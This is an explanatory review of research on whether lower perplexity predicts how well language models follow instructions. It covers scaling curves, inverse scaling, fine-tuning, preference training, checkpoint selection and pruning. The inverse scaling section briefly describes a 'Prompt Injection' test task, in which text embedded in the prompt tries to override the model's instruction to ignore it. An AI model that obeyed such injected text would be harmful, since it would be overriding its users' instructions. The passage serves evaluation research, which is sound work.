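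The main source is Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, who analysed over 6,000 checkpoints. For each training setup they collected 200 to 800 checkpoints, measured two losses on each, and fitted a curve of this form:

answer loss = K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

The text loss is cross-entropy on general text. The answer loss is cross-entropy on the correct answer to a test question, given the question, so it is the logarithm of reference perplexity. E₁ and E₂ are the estimated lowest text loss and answer loss that a model trained on that data could reach, and K and κ come from the fit. As an invented example, if E₁ is 0.60 bits per byte, E₂ is 0.40, K is 1 and κ is 1.3, the predicted answer loss is 0.52 for a model with a text loss of 0.80 and 0.45 for a model with a text loss of 0.70.

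Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the curve hardly moved when they changed the model's size, context length or training algorithm settings. It moved only slightly when they replaced a Transformer with Mamba, which has a quite different network design. But changing the pretraining data shifted it substantially, and even removing duplicate documents from one corpus had a visible effect. The correspondence therefore applies to models that share their training data, which models from different developers rarely do.

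Lourie and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with accuracy in place of answer loss. They trained small models, of 4 million to 268 million parameters, on one collection of educational web pages. On each of six tests, accuracy plotted against loss fell along a single curve, though sometimes a noisy one, even when they randomized the network's dimensions. They conclude that a researcher improving a model's design, with the data fixed, can compare designs by loss alone, because a design that needs less compute to reach every loss also needs less to reach every capability.

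None of these tests involves a constraint. Lourie and colleagues used six multiple-choice tests of science, general knowledge and reading, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues used nine similar tests covering common sense and exam questions. The evaluator compares the probabilities of the listed answers, or looks up the loss on the correct one, so the model never writes a reply that could exceed a word limit or use the wrong format. The correspondence may well extend to constraints, though, at least for base models.

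Even if models with equal loss always had equal scores, lower perplexity would not necessarily mean better scores. A task on which every model gets worse as its loss improves would still meet this condition. Lourie and colleagues point out that the curve connecting loss to scores need not be predictable or even go in one direction. The answer loss can also improve without changing the answers. One Mamba model never beat random guessing on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, yet the formula described its answer loss there as well as anywhere else.

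### How many tasks improve predictably

*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), by Gadre and colleagues, relates loss to average performance over many tasks and leaves the prediction of individual tasks to future work. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 of those tasks and looked at each separately. They checked whether the results followed a formula such as

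score = a × exp(c × loss) + b

where a, b and c come from the fit. (The paper labels the input "perplexity" but describes exponentiating the cross-entropy, so "loss" seems to be what it means.) If c is 1, the exponential is simply perplexity, and the score is a straight-line function of it.

Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, fitted well. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, fluctuated, showed no trend, or improved suddenly along an S-shaped curve.

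This figure includes only the tasks on which one could have extrapolated from small models to large ones. The share on which lower perplexity helps is probably higher, because performance can also improve suddenly or follow a noisy upward trend. The results for the 46 tasks also come from a single set of models. When Lourie and colleagues (2025) compared ten of the tasks with results from another research group, performance on a test of common-sense questions changed direction in one set of results and improved smoothly in the other. The two groups had used different prompts and different numbers of answer options.

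The choice of text for measuring perplexity matters too. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web-based corpora, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of conversational question answering. The RedPajama models reached good scores at a worse perplexity than the C4 models when perplexity was measured on C4, but the pattern reversed when it was measured on computer code, even though the models' answers were the same. RedPajama contains a good deal of code, which presumably lowers its models' perplexity on code without helping them much in conversation. Anyone relating compliance to perplexity across models would face the same problem and would have to justify the choice of text.

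### Gains in perplexity against gains in accuracy

Low perplexity and compliance can correlate across very different models simply because large models do better on both. Iyer and Shani (2026), in *Every Part Has Its Role*, come closer to a fair test because all their models start from the open eight-billion-parameter model Llama-3-8B. They trained copies of it further on scientific abstracts, news, YouTube comments or a mixture. For some copies, they replaced nouns, verbs or adjectives in the training text with synonyms or broader terms, for example changing "coach" to "trainer". Each of these copies had a matched control trained on repeats of the original sentences instead.

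For each copy, they calculated how much lower its perplexity was than its control's, averaged over four held-out corpora, and how much higher its accuracy was, averaged over seven classification tasks such as detecting spam or hate speech. The correlation between these two differences was 0.38 (p = 0.033) when a language model had chosen the replacement words in context and 0.30 (p = 0.096) when the words came from a dictionary.

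The correlation of 0.38 means that differences in perplexity account for about 14% of the variation in accuracy gains. The design implies only 32 altered models for each source of words, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.04 to 0.64. The models showed all four combinations of better or worse perplexity with better or worse accuracy. For example, verb replacement in scientific abstracts made perplexity worse on average, but the models trained on broader verbs gained 4.5 percentage points in accuracy, the largest average gain for verbs in any setting.

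Iyer and Shani measured accuracy, not compliance. They fine-tuned each model as a classifier that outputs a label, so the models wrote no responses and had no instructions to follow. If perplexity is this loosely related to accuracy among copies of one model, we have little reason to expect a closer relationship with compliance.

### Instructions that contradict a habit

Better prediction presumably helps a little with most instructions or makes no difference. But some instructions, like the word bans in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, require text that a good predictor gives a low probability. That study used a single model. A model that predicts ordinary text better than another will often give the obvious but banned word an even higher probability, so it might violate the ban more often.

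McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest to find tasks of this sort. They define inverse scaling as performance that gets worse as loss on the training objective gets better. The contest drew 99 submissions, and 11 won prizes. In four of the winning tasks, the researchers put the failure down to a preference for memorized text over instructions in the prompt:

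- Resisting Correction asks for an exact copy of a sentence that contains a mistake. One sentence includes the misspelling "prios", and the model has to choose between "prios" and "priors".
- Memo Trap asks for a phrase that begins like a famous quotation but ends differently.
- Redefine gives a familiar symbol a new meaning, for instance by setting π to 462, and then asks a question that depends on it.
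- Prompt Injection tells the model to ignore any instructions in the text that follows, which then contains one.

Human annotators agreed with the intended answers to all four tasks in every example they checked. On Resisting Correction, small models usually copied the mistake, and larger ones corrected it more often. The standard explanation for inverse scaling, given in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is that the wrong answer can be more probable than the right one under the language-modelling objective, so a larger and more confident model chooses it more consistently.

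McKenzie and colleagues define inverse scaling in terms of loss, but their graphs plot results against training compute. Within a family of models, more compute lowers loss fairly reliably, so compute is a reasonable substitute for loss there, but they warn that comparisons between families can mislead. The contest selected tasks because performance on them got worse as models scaled up, so its results show that such tasks exist but not how common they are among the instructions people give.

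Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested an early version of these results on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and used about five times the training computation of any model in the original comparison. Performance still got steadily worse as model size increased on only four of the 11 tasks. It improved throughout on one task, and fell and then recovered on the other six. These six included Resisting Correction and Memo Trap, but not Redefine or Prompt Injection. Adding one worked example to the prompt halted or reversed the decline on the four tasks that had got steadily worse.

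Wei and colleagues speculate that each task contains an easier "distractor" task, such as fixing the spelling. In this account, small models can do neither task, medium-sized ones can do only the distractor, and large ones can tell which task the prompt requires. They also caution that a task is not necessarily solved when performance recovers at larger sizes. On Resisting Correction, the largest PaLM model was still not clearly better than the smallest. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reran nine of the tasks on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Results mostly stayed level or improved as the reasoning got longer, and on Resisting Correction every model improved. That experiment varied the length of the reasoning but not the models themselves, so it does not show whether lower perplexity helps.

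### Habits from instruction tuning

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse IFEval*, argue that models acquire habits from instruction tuning as well as from text prediction, because the example responses used in tuning follow their own conventions: answers are correct, well formatted and easy to read, and code has comments. They built a benchmark of 1,012 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, that ask for the opposite. A prompt may ask for code without comments, advice with no lists or paragraph breaks, or a deliberately wrong answer. Language models judge the responses, and the researchers report that tuning the judging procedure raised agreement with human experts from 88% to 98%.

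On the English questions, scores ranged from 75.7 for OpenAI's o3, the best of the 2025 models tested, down to 30.4. The low score belongs to a version of Qwen3, an open family from Alibaba, and the family allows a rough comparison of size with training. Each of two sizes comes as an "Instruct" version, which answers directly, and a "Thinking" version, which reasons first:

| Qwen3 version | Overall score | Deliberately wrong answers | Correcting a faulty question |
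|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion, Instruct | 30.4 | 14.3 | 27.0 |
| 30 billion, Thinking | 49.2 | 57.4 | 11.1 |
| 235 billion, Instruct | 40.3 | 21.9 | 34.8 |
| 235 billion, Thinking | 54.2 | 58.4 | 5.9 |

Increasing the parameter count eightfold raised the overall score by 5 to 10 points. Switching from Instruct to Thinking raised it by 14 to 19 points, so the smaller Thinking model clearly outscored the larger Instruct model. But the switch also made the models much worse at correcting a faulty question. A single number such as perplexity would be unlikely to track both the higher overall score and the decline in correction.

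Zhang and colleagues did not measure perplexity, and they inferred their explanation about training conventions from how annotators work. If the explanation is right, fitting the example responses more closely could strengthen the habits that the benchmark tests. It would be interesting to plot reference perplexity on ordinary tuning examples against these scores.

### Instruction following by model size

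Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, distinguish a model's ability to do a task from whether it follows an instruction to depart from that task. They gave five instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, the same questions under two instructions. Under the standard instruction, the models had to give the right answer. Under the other, they had to give an incorrect option in a multiple-choice test, the opposite of a text's sentiment, or twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. Each instruction had three wordings, and the results are averages over them.

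Their main measure is the instruction-following failure rate. Among the questions that a model answers correctly under the standard instruction, it is the share for which the model gives that same correct answer when told to do otherwise:

failure rate = (correct under both instructions) ÷ (correct under the standard instruction)

Suppose a model normally answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and still gives the right answer to 60 of those 80 when asked for a wrong one. Its failure rate is 75%. The other 20 questions don't count, since the model may answer them wrongly because it doesn't know the right answer.

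| Parameters | Reading comprehension | Hard science questions | Film reviews | Arithmetic (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7% | 79.8% | 93.6% | 60.7% |
| 2 billion | 98.0% | 92.1% | 84.1% | 21.5% |
| 4 billion | 80.7% | 36.1% | 36.8% | 19.9% |
| 9 billion | 25.1% | 20.1% | 49.9% | 5.2% |
| 27 billion | 4.2% | 0.5% | 8.6% | 17.7% |

The 2-billion-parameter model answered 81% of the reading questions correctly but almost never gave a wrong answer when asked for one. At 27 billion parameters, such failures were rare on most of the nine datasets. The larger models were better at overriding the tendency to answer correctly, which is the opposite of inverse scaling, where performance worsens with size.

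A model that picked at random would have a failure rate of 25% with four options and 50% with two ("positive" and "negative"). The 9-billion-parameter model's average failure rates on reading comprehension and film reviews are no better than chance. Its film-review failure rate also varies widely between wordings, with a standard deviation of 37 points, so the model may follow one wording and ignore another.

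The failure rate rose between 0.8 and 2 billion parameters on all three multiple-choice datasets. This looks like the distractor pattern that Wei and colleagues proposed, in which a model first gets better at the usual task and only later learns when not to do it. The evidence is weak, because results at these sizes also varied widely with the wording on two of the three datasets. The rise in arithmetic failures at 27 billion parameters seems better supported. That model solved about 175 of the 180 problems under the standard instruction but, when asked to double the answer, returned it undoubled for roughly 30 of them. The 2-billion model's 21.5% failure rate is based on only about 11 problems.

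For arithmetic, a low failure rate doesn't guarantee compliance, because the measure counts only the ordinary answer as a failure. If the ordinary answer is 12 and the instruction requires 24, a reply of 25 breaks the instruction but isn't counted. Farajidizaji and Raina also tested only one model family and one unusual instruction for each kind of task.

### Why these comparisons cannot isolate perplexity

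The studies differ in what they measured:

| Study | What varied | Outcome | Loss or perplexity compared with outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayilvahanan and colleagues | Data, design, size | Loss on correct answers | Yes |
| Lourie and colleagues (2026) | Design, size, length of training | Accuracy | Yes |
| Lourie and colleagues (2025) | Data, size | Task scores | Yes |
| Iyer and Shani | Words in the training text | Classification accuracy | Yes |
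| McKenzie and colleagues | Training computation | Choice of the instructed answer, among other tasks | No |
| Wei and colleagues | Size | The same tasks | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Model and developer | Compliance, by model judge | No |
| Farajidizaji and Raina | Size | Return to the usual answer | No |

The four papers that used loss or perplexity as a predictor measured accuracy or loss on answers. The four that tested instructions used size, computation or no specific predictor. Inferring a relationship between perplexity and compliance from these results requires assuming that the larger model also had the lower perplexity. That assumption is fairly safe for base models of one family trained on similar data, but much less safe after instruction tuning, which can raise perplexity on ordinary text.

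Measuring perplexity on the five Qwen3.5 models would not distinguish perplexity from model size as a predictor of the failure rate. Anything that changes steadily with size, such as the number of layers or the disk space used, will appear to predict it. Comparing models from different developers avoids this problem but introduces differences in data, tokenizers and instruction tuning. The Qwen3 results suggest that instruction tuning can matter more than an eightfold difference in size.

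Researchers also cannot change a model's perplexity in isolation. Perplexity summarizes the model's probabilities, so lowering it means changing those probabilities through more data, more parameters or some other route. Researchers can test whether different routes to the same perplexity lead to the same compliance. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran this kind of test for question answering. To do the same for constraints, researchers would train base models of several sizes and designs on the same text, stop each at the same loss, give them identical instruction tuning, and count violations. If the violation rates matched at each loss, perplexity would be a useful guide to compliance within that setup, whether the rates rose or fell as loss decreased.

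## Fine-tuning experiments

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of text. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning is cleaner than comparing models of different sizes, because the starting model and the tokenizer stay the same. In these experiments, perplexity and compliance tend to improve together when the text used to measure perplexity satisfies the constraint. When it doesn't, one often improves without the other.

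### Books without the letter "e"

In *Most Language Models can be Poets too*, Roush, Basu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the medium-sized GPT-2 on Lipogram-e, a dataset of English books that avoid the letter "e": Ernest Vincent Wright's *Gadsby*, Georges Perec's *A Void*, and Christian Bök's *Eunoia* without the one chapter that uses the letter. They then measured the model's perplexity on a held-out part of the dataset and how often it ignored the ban on "e". They repeated each measurement with a filter that blocks every token containing an "e".

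| Model | Perplexity | Errors | Perplexity with filter | Errors with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, untuned | 237.37 | 28.2% | 211.53 | 0% |
| 5 epochs | 78.24 | 0.5% | 77.99 | 0% |
| 20 epochs | 75.58 | 0.3% | 75.10 | 0% |

Perplexity and errors fall together, as expected when every training sentence obeys the ban. But fifteen extra epochs lowered the error rate by only another 0.2 percentage points. A language model normally gives every token in its vocabulary some probability, so better prediction can make the banned tokens rare but not impossible. The filter removes them completely, and it hardly changes perplexity in the tuned models.

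The filter also helps estimate how much of the improvement in perplexity came from learning the ban, assuming that Roush and colleagues rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to one after blocking tokens. Filtering lowers the untuned model's loss by ln(237.37 ÷ 211.53), or 0.115 nats per token, which is the loss due to the probability the model had placed on tokens with an "e". After five epochs of fine-tuning, filtering lowers the loss by only 0.003 nats per token. Fine-tuning lowered the total loss by 1.110 nats per token, so learning the ban accounts for about a tenth of the improvement. The rest came from better predictions among the allowed tokens, for example because the model learned the vocabulary and style of these books.

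Between 5 and 20 epochs, the loss from the remaining "e" tokens rises from 0.003 to 0.006 nats, while the reported error rate falls. These differences are small enough to be noise.

A bigger problem is that Roush and colleagues never define their error rate. It could be the share of tokens, words or whole passages that contain an "e", and they don't give the number or length of the samples. The model complies almost perfectly if 0.3% of passages break the ban, but if 0.3% of words do, independently of one another, 78% of 500-word passages contain at least one violation. Roush and colleagues also never ask the model to avoid the letter. It picks up the ban by imitating the books, which is a different skill from obeying a ban stated in a prompt.

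### Rising perplexity and better ratings

Most fine-tuning experiments measure perplexity on held-out text that follows no particular constraint, and they also measure the general quality of responses. In these experiments, perplexity can get worse while the responses get better.

In the best-known example, *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 prompts and responses. As training continued, they measured the model's perplexity on 2,000 held-out examples from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and had ChatGPT rate the helpfulness of the model's responses from 1 to 6. Both perplexity and the ratings rose. They saw similar trends in models with 7 and 30 billion parameters and with other mixtures of training data. Because perplexity didn't help them choose a checkpoint, they picked one by hand from between the fifth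 and tenth epochs, using 50 development prompts.

Overconfidence is a likely reason for the rise in reference perplexity, though the paper does not test it. After many passes over 1,000 examples, a model may give one wording a very high probability, so that its perplexity rises sharply whenever a Stack Exchange user worded an answer differently. The accuracy and confidence formula of Veličković and colleagues implies that a model's choices can improve while its perplexity gets worse.

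ChatGPT's ratings are a poor substitute for a compliance rate. The description of the top grade mentions headings, bullet points and numbered lists, so the scale might reward a list even where the prompt forbids one. The paper's most relevant evidence on compliance is an informal test of formatting. The original model could not consistently follow requests for a particular format, such as a summary in bullet points. Zhou, Liu and colleagues added six training examples with formatting constraints and report that responses greatly improved, including for a marketing plan, a format absent from the training data. They show two examples of the improvement but give no counts. Six examples among a thousand would probably have little effect on Stack Exchange perplexity, so this gain in compliance may not show up in perplexity.

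OpenAI's researchers had noticed a similar pattern a year earlier while developing InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first fine-tuned GPT-3 for 16 epochs on responses written by hired labellers. The model began to overfit after one epoch, as measured by validation loss, which is the cross-entropy on held-out examples and therefore the logarithm of reference perplexity. Further epochs nevertheless improved both human preference ratings and the score from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer. The researchers used the reward model score to select the final checkpoint.

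Ouyang and colleagues had labellers record whether each response satisfied any explicit constraint in the prompt, such as a maximum of two paragraphs. The finished InstructGPT models, which had also received preference training, satisfied such constraints more often than GPT-3 did. However, they give no constraint scores for successive epochs, so we can't tell whether compliance improved while validation loss was rising.

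### Choosing a checkpoint by its loss

Several newer papers have tested validation loss for choosing among checkpoints, a practical version of the same question. Selecting by reference perplexity would give the same checkpoint as selecting by validation loss.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, analysed 75 fine-tuning runs on mathematics and common-sense questions. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss gave an accuracy 0.76 percentage points lower than keeping the final checkpoint (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.32). In 12 new runs on common-sense questions, accuracy was 0.96 points lower. Both differences are modest compared with the typical gap of 3.5 points between the best and worst checkpoints in a run.

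Choosing checkpoints by validation loss would have reduced performance more for agents, which are models that take a series of actions to complete a task. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, a 2026 paper on collecting training data for agents, validation loss was lowest after the first epoch in 10 of 11 runs, but the checkpoint with the highest success rate always came from the third epoch or later. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have lowered the success rate by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points.

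Code generation provides a counterexample. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) reports validation losses of 0.409, 0.389, 0.444 and 0.501 after one, two, three and five epochs on one coding benchmark, and the model with the lowest loss, trained for two epochs, was also among the best at solving problems. The measure of success may explain the difference. A problem counts as solved if any of about a hundred attempts passes, so varied attempts are an advantage, and an overconfident model will tend to repeat the same one. This measure is close to the coverage that Chen and colleagues studied and differs from the compliance rate of a single response.

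A rising loss can also warn of problems that do not yet show in a model's scores. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) describes models whose scores kept improving over more epochs of supervised fine-tuning while their validation loss rose. The models with higher loss then gained less from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model generates responses and receives rewards for good ones. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning therefore has reason to watch the loss even if the responses look better.

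All of these papers measure accuracy, task success or working code. They are good evidence against choosing a checkpoint by validation loss alone, but they don't show which checkpoint breaks the fewest instructions.

### Preference training makes models worse predictors

Preference training can raise perplexity much more than overfitting in supervised fine-tuning does. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared base models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families with versions trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. They measured perplexity on nine corpora, including web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers, recent news, instruction data and three sets of chat conversations. The RLHF models had consistently higher perplexity than their base models, even on the chat data.

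Li and colleagues trained the base models and the RLHF models further on each corpus to test whether a little retraining would restore the RLHF models' ability to predict these texts. The RLHF models remained worse. They also tested whether the RLHF models had only become overconfident while still ranking words in the right order. Llama 2 predicted the last word of a story passage, and the score was the number of wrong words it ranked above the right one. After RLHF, the average rose from 7.62 to 9.99 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 6.18 to 8.64 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Overconfidence alone would not have changed the ranking, so it cannot explain all of the damage.

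Their explanation is that RLHF concentrates probability on a smaller set of texts that the model can predict well. When an RLHF model continues its own writing, its most probable token has an average probability of nearly 0.9. For base models, the figure is well below 0.7, whether they continue their own text or someone else's. The RLHF models' self-perplexity is correspondingly lower than the base models', but their perplexity on other people's text is higher.

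The concentration also appears in whole responses. Li and colleagues drew 100 responses to each of 80 prompts and looked for repeated passages. In the RLHF models, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in an average of about 60% of the responses to a prompt. Many responses shared several long passages in the same order, with more varied text in between. Li and colleagues call these passages anchor spans and compare them to a blueprint. The base models showed no such structure, even after the researchers adjusted the sampling settings to give both kinds of model similar overall variety.

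Anchor spans may help a model write a coherent long response, because it reliably reaches familiar points later in the text. They also make it worse at predicting documents that don't contain them. Li and colleagues suspect that this trade-off is fundamental, because a system that pursues a goal over hundreds of tokens has to limit uncertainty about its own next steps, while a good predictor has to preserve the real uncertainty about what other people will write. They argue for this but have not proven it. The experiments cover only two base model families, and the researchers did not repeat the training with different random seeds.

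None of this measures compliance, which could improve or worsen. More concentrated probabilities should reduce stray errors, much as a lower temperature does. But if a prompt forbids something that usually appears in an anchor span, the ban may be harder for the model to follow. The study does establish that preference training normally worsens perplexity on ordinary text, even chat data, and that worse perplexity is not in itself a sign that a model follows instructions badly.

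### Tracking IFEval during fine-tuning

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) come closest to a direct test in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned models, mainly the eight-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, on four tasks from customers of their company, Baseten, with 5,000 examples per task. Separate runs lasted one, two, four or eight epochs. For each run, they measured validation loss on the customer's task, a language model's rating of the responses to that task, and the prompt-level strict score on IFEval.

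| Stage of training | Validation loss | Rated task performance | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned to two epochs | Falls steeply | Rises on most tasks | Falls from 0.78 |
| Two to eight epochs | Rises, by 40–120% on harder tasks | Holds or rises | Falls further in about half of the cases |

In the worst case described, a Qwen3 model's IFEval score fell from 0.73 after two epochs of training on customer-support data to 0.34 after eight. On tasks that mainly involve extracting information, the score was already low and stayed flat. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, did not prevent the decline.

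Validation loss improved over the first two epochs and then worsened, while compliance, as measured by IFEval, fell throughout. Someone who looked only at the later epochs would therefore conclude that validation loss is a good guide to IFEval scores. The likely reason for the mismatch in the first two epochs is that the loss measures fit to one customer's task, whereas IFEval tests instructions that the training data mostly doesn't contain. Similarly, training on one customer's task lowered the average score on each of the other three.

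In one case, two training procedures reached almost the same loss with very different compliance. O'Neill and colleagues repeated an eight-epoch run on the customer-support data without the usual gradual reduction in the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. This run had a validation loss of 0.13 (a perplexity of about 1.14) and an IFEval score of 0.15, while the normal run had a loss of 0.14 (about 1.15) and a score of 0.39. The difference of 24 percentage points is hard to dismiss, although it comes from a single pair of runs.

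A comparison of two optimizers, the algorithms that turn errors into changes to the weights, supports the same conclusion. On all four tasks, a newer optimizer called Muon matched the loss of the standard AdamW or beat it by at most 0.012 nats. Muon's IFEval score was higher on all four, by an average of 0.09, while the task ratings were about the same. Across the eight resulting models, the rank correlation between loss and IFEval was −0.36. IFEval correlated more strongly, at −0.71, with a measure of how sharply the loss responds to small changes in the weights. With only eight models, neither correlation is precise.

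Loss was a much better guide to performance on the customers' own tasks. O'Neill and colleagues compared 220 results from runs that varied only the learning rate and batch size (the number of examples processed per training step) within each combination of model, task and tuning method. Lower loss generally went with higher ratings, with rank correlations from −0.38 to −0.88. On the customer-support task, where the rating was a pass rate for following instructions, this relationship held for three of the four combinations of model and tuning method.

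The origin of the training data probably explains much of this. The researchers made each example by revising a model's draft until it passed the evaluation they later used to rate the tuned models. As with Lipogram-e, the more closely the model fit text that met the requirements, the more likely it was to meet them. The result may not hold for less carefully checked training data.

Even on the task a model is fine-tuned for, a lower loss doesn't guarantee usable output. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to write a person's comment and then label its position on an issue. After one epoch, the validation loss fell from 4.35 to 2.51. But the selected checkpoints labelled positions correctly only 19.50% of the time, against 27.78% for the untuned model under the same generation settings. The tuned models also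 produced more invalid outputs, some of which reached the length limit before giving a label. The comments presumably made up most of the tokens, so a model could lower its loss by imitating them without producing a correct label.

### Supervised and preference training on one constraint

*Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (Mahesh, 2025) compared supervised and preference training on a constraint that a program can check. Each prompt gives the model the start of a sentence, such as "The nurse was", to complete in 8 to 15 words. To comply, the sentence must contain at least one of ten "agentic" words, such as "confident" or "decisive", and at least one of ten "communal" words, such as "caring" or "loyal". The aim is to avoid gender-stereotyped descriptions.

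Both methods started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For supervised training, Mahesh used 750 sentences that contained both kinds of word. For preference training, he used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Each of the 750 pairs contained one sentence with both kinds of word and one unbalanced sentence. The table also includes two variants of Ctrl-G, which forces words to appear during generation, and INLP, which removes gender information from the model's internal representations.

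| Method | Sentences with both kinds of word | Mean judge perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-G, either kind required | 0% | 20.31 |
| Ctrl-G, both kinds required | 100% | 29.53 |
| INLP | 0.09% | 33.57 |
| Supervised training | 99.87% | 67.77 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 4.51% | 76.77 |

Mahesh describes an inverse relationship between control and fluency. His figures support this for the two Ctrl-G variants, where requiring both kinds of word raised perplexity by 45%. Across all five rows, however, compliance jumps between almost none and almost complete as perplexity rises. The perplexity gap between supervised and preference training is also too small to rely on. The three DPO runs, which differed only in random seed, had mean perplexities from 57.54 to 94.53, and the lowest was below the supervised average.

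These perplexities measure how well GPT-2 (GPT-2 Large, according to the paper's results section) predicts each method's sentences, not how well the tuned models predict text. Ctrl-G has an unfair advantage because it used GPT-2 Large to write its sentences and searched for highly probable ones. The other three methods used Llama, so GPT-2 would probably assign their sentences higher perplexity even if they were equally fluent.

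The gap in compliance is enormous, but the explanation is less certain. Mahesh concludes that preference training cannot teach a requirement for two things at once, because each pair only ranks one response above another. That seems too strong, since unbalanced sentences appeared among the rejected responses and the pairs therefore did contain information about needing both. He also gives a more convincing reason, which follows from the DPO loss:

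loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p(preferred) ÷ p₀(preferred)) − ln(p(rejected) ÷ p₀(rejected))])

Here p is the probability under the model in training, and p₀ is the probability under the original model. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β was 0.1. Suppose training raises the probability of a preferred sentence from one in a million to one in ten thousand and leaves the rejected one unchanged. The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.489, although the model will still almost never write the preferred sentence. In supervised training, by contrast, the loss is low only when the example itself has a high probability.

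The setup also favoured supervised training. The supervised examples came from 18 sentence templates, so the model could comply by reproducing a few simple patterns, and the learning rate was four times DPO's. Mahesh also applied preference training directly to the released Llama model, whereas Ouyang and colleagues applied it to a model that had already learned from demonstrations. All the sentences came from one short prompt format, but Mahesh does not report how often the Llama model complied before tuning. The three other models he tested without tuning never combined the two kinds of word, so 4.51% could be an improvement on the untuned Llama model.

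The prompt never mentions the constraint, so the DPO model was not disobeying an instruction when it left out one kind of word. The supervised model was imitating its training sentences, much as GPT-2 imitated the books in Lipogram-e. Mahesh did not measure each tuned model's perplexity on held-out sentences that contain both kinds of word, which would be needed to connect these results to predictive fit.

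## Pruning and quantization experiments

Developers compress a model to make it smaller or faster, either by pruning, which removes some of its parameters, or by quantization, which stores them less precisely. The effects of compression are simpler to study than those of fine-tuning, which changes a model's perplexity while teaching it something new, making the two hard to separate. During compression, the model learns no new text, and researchers choose how much to compress it, so they can follow perplexity and compliance in one model as the damage grows. Severe compression usually worsens both, but a small rise in perplexity is a poor guide to which abilities have suffered.

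### How compression works

Language models usually store each parameter in 16 bits. Four-bit quantization leaves only 16 possible values for a parameter. If these run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, for example, 0.337 rounds to 0.3. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), a comparison of compression methods, reports that four-bit quantization shrinks Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B from 15.0 to 5.4 gigabytes.

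Unstructured pruning sets to zero the individual parameters that seem to matter least. Pruning in the 2:4 pattern requires two zeros in every group of four parameters, which suitable chips can use to run faster. In von Rad and colleagues' tests, this pattern raised speed by over 70%, while the same number of zeros in arbitrary positions hardly changed it. Structural pruning removes whole components, such as attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens.

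Most methods use a small sample of text, the calibration data, to decide which parameters matter. One approach estimates how much the model's cross-entropy on that text would change if a parameter became zero:

importance ≈ |slope of the loss with respect to the parameter × value of the parameter|

Some pruning methods use the slope of the loss on calibration data to estimate the effect of removing a parameter. If the slope is −0.5 and the parameter is 0.02, setting it to zero would raise the loss by about 0.01. SparseGPT, a popular pruning method, is instead designed to keep each layer's output on the calibration data close to the original. Both approaches protect the model's behaviour on the calibration data, which is often ordinary web or encyclopedia text. Pruning may therefore harm perplexity on similar text less than it harms abilities that aren't needed to predict this text.

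Developers then typically check the compressed model's corpus perplexity, most often on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The scores before and after compression are comparable because compression does not change the tokenizer. Von Rad and colleagues observe that much of the compression literature relies on this check and on tests of factual knowledge. They suspect that researchers have in effect optimized their methods for the tests they use to validate them.

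### Instruction following after structural pruning

Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, pruned the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B at ratios from 10% to 70%. At 30% pruning, the model's IFEval score fell from 0.74 to 0.41, and it lost most of its ability to produce JSON that fits a prescribed schema. Accuracy on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning declined more gradually, with over half of it remaining at 50% pruning. Language modelling, measured by a grammar test and by perplexity on WikiText and web text, declined last. Salim and colleagues conclude that perplexity is not a reliable measure of quality for compressed models.

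The perplexities appear only in a chart, without printed values, so we can't say how far perplexity had risen when IFEval reached 0.41. Which measure appears to worsen first also depends somewhat on the scale. Accuracy can't fall below zero, while perplexity can rise without limit, and there is no obvious way to compare a 10% rise in perplexity with a 10% fall in accuracy. There is good evidence that instruction following suffers badly at 30% pruning, but weaker evidence that perplexity gives no warning of this.

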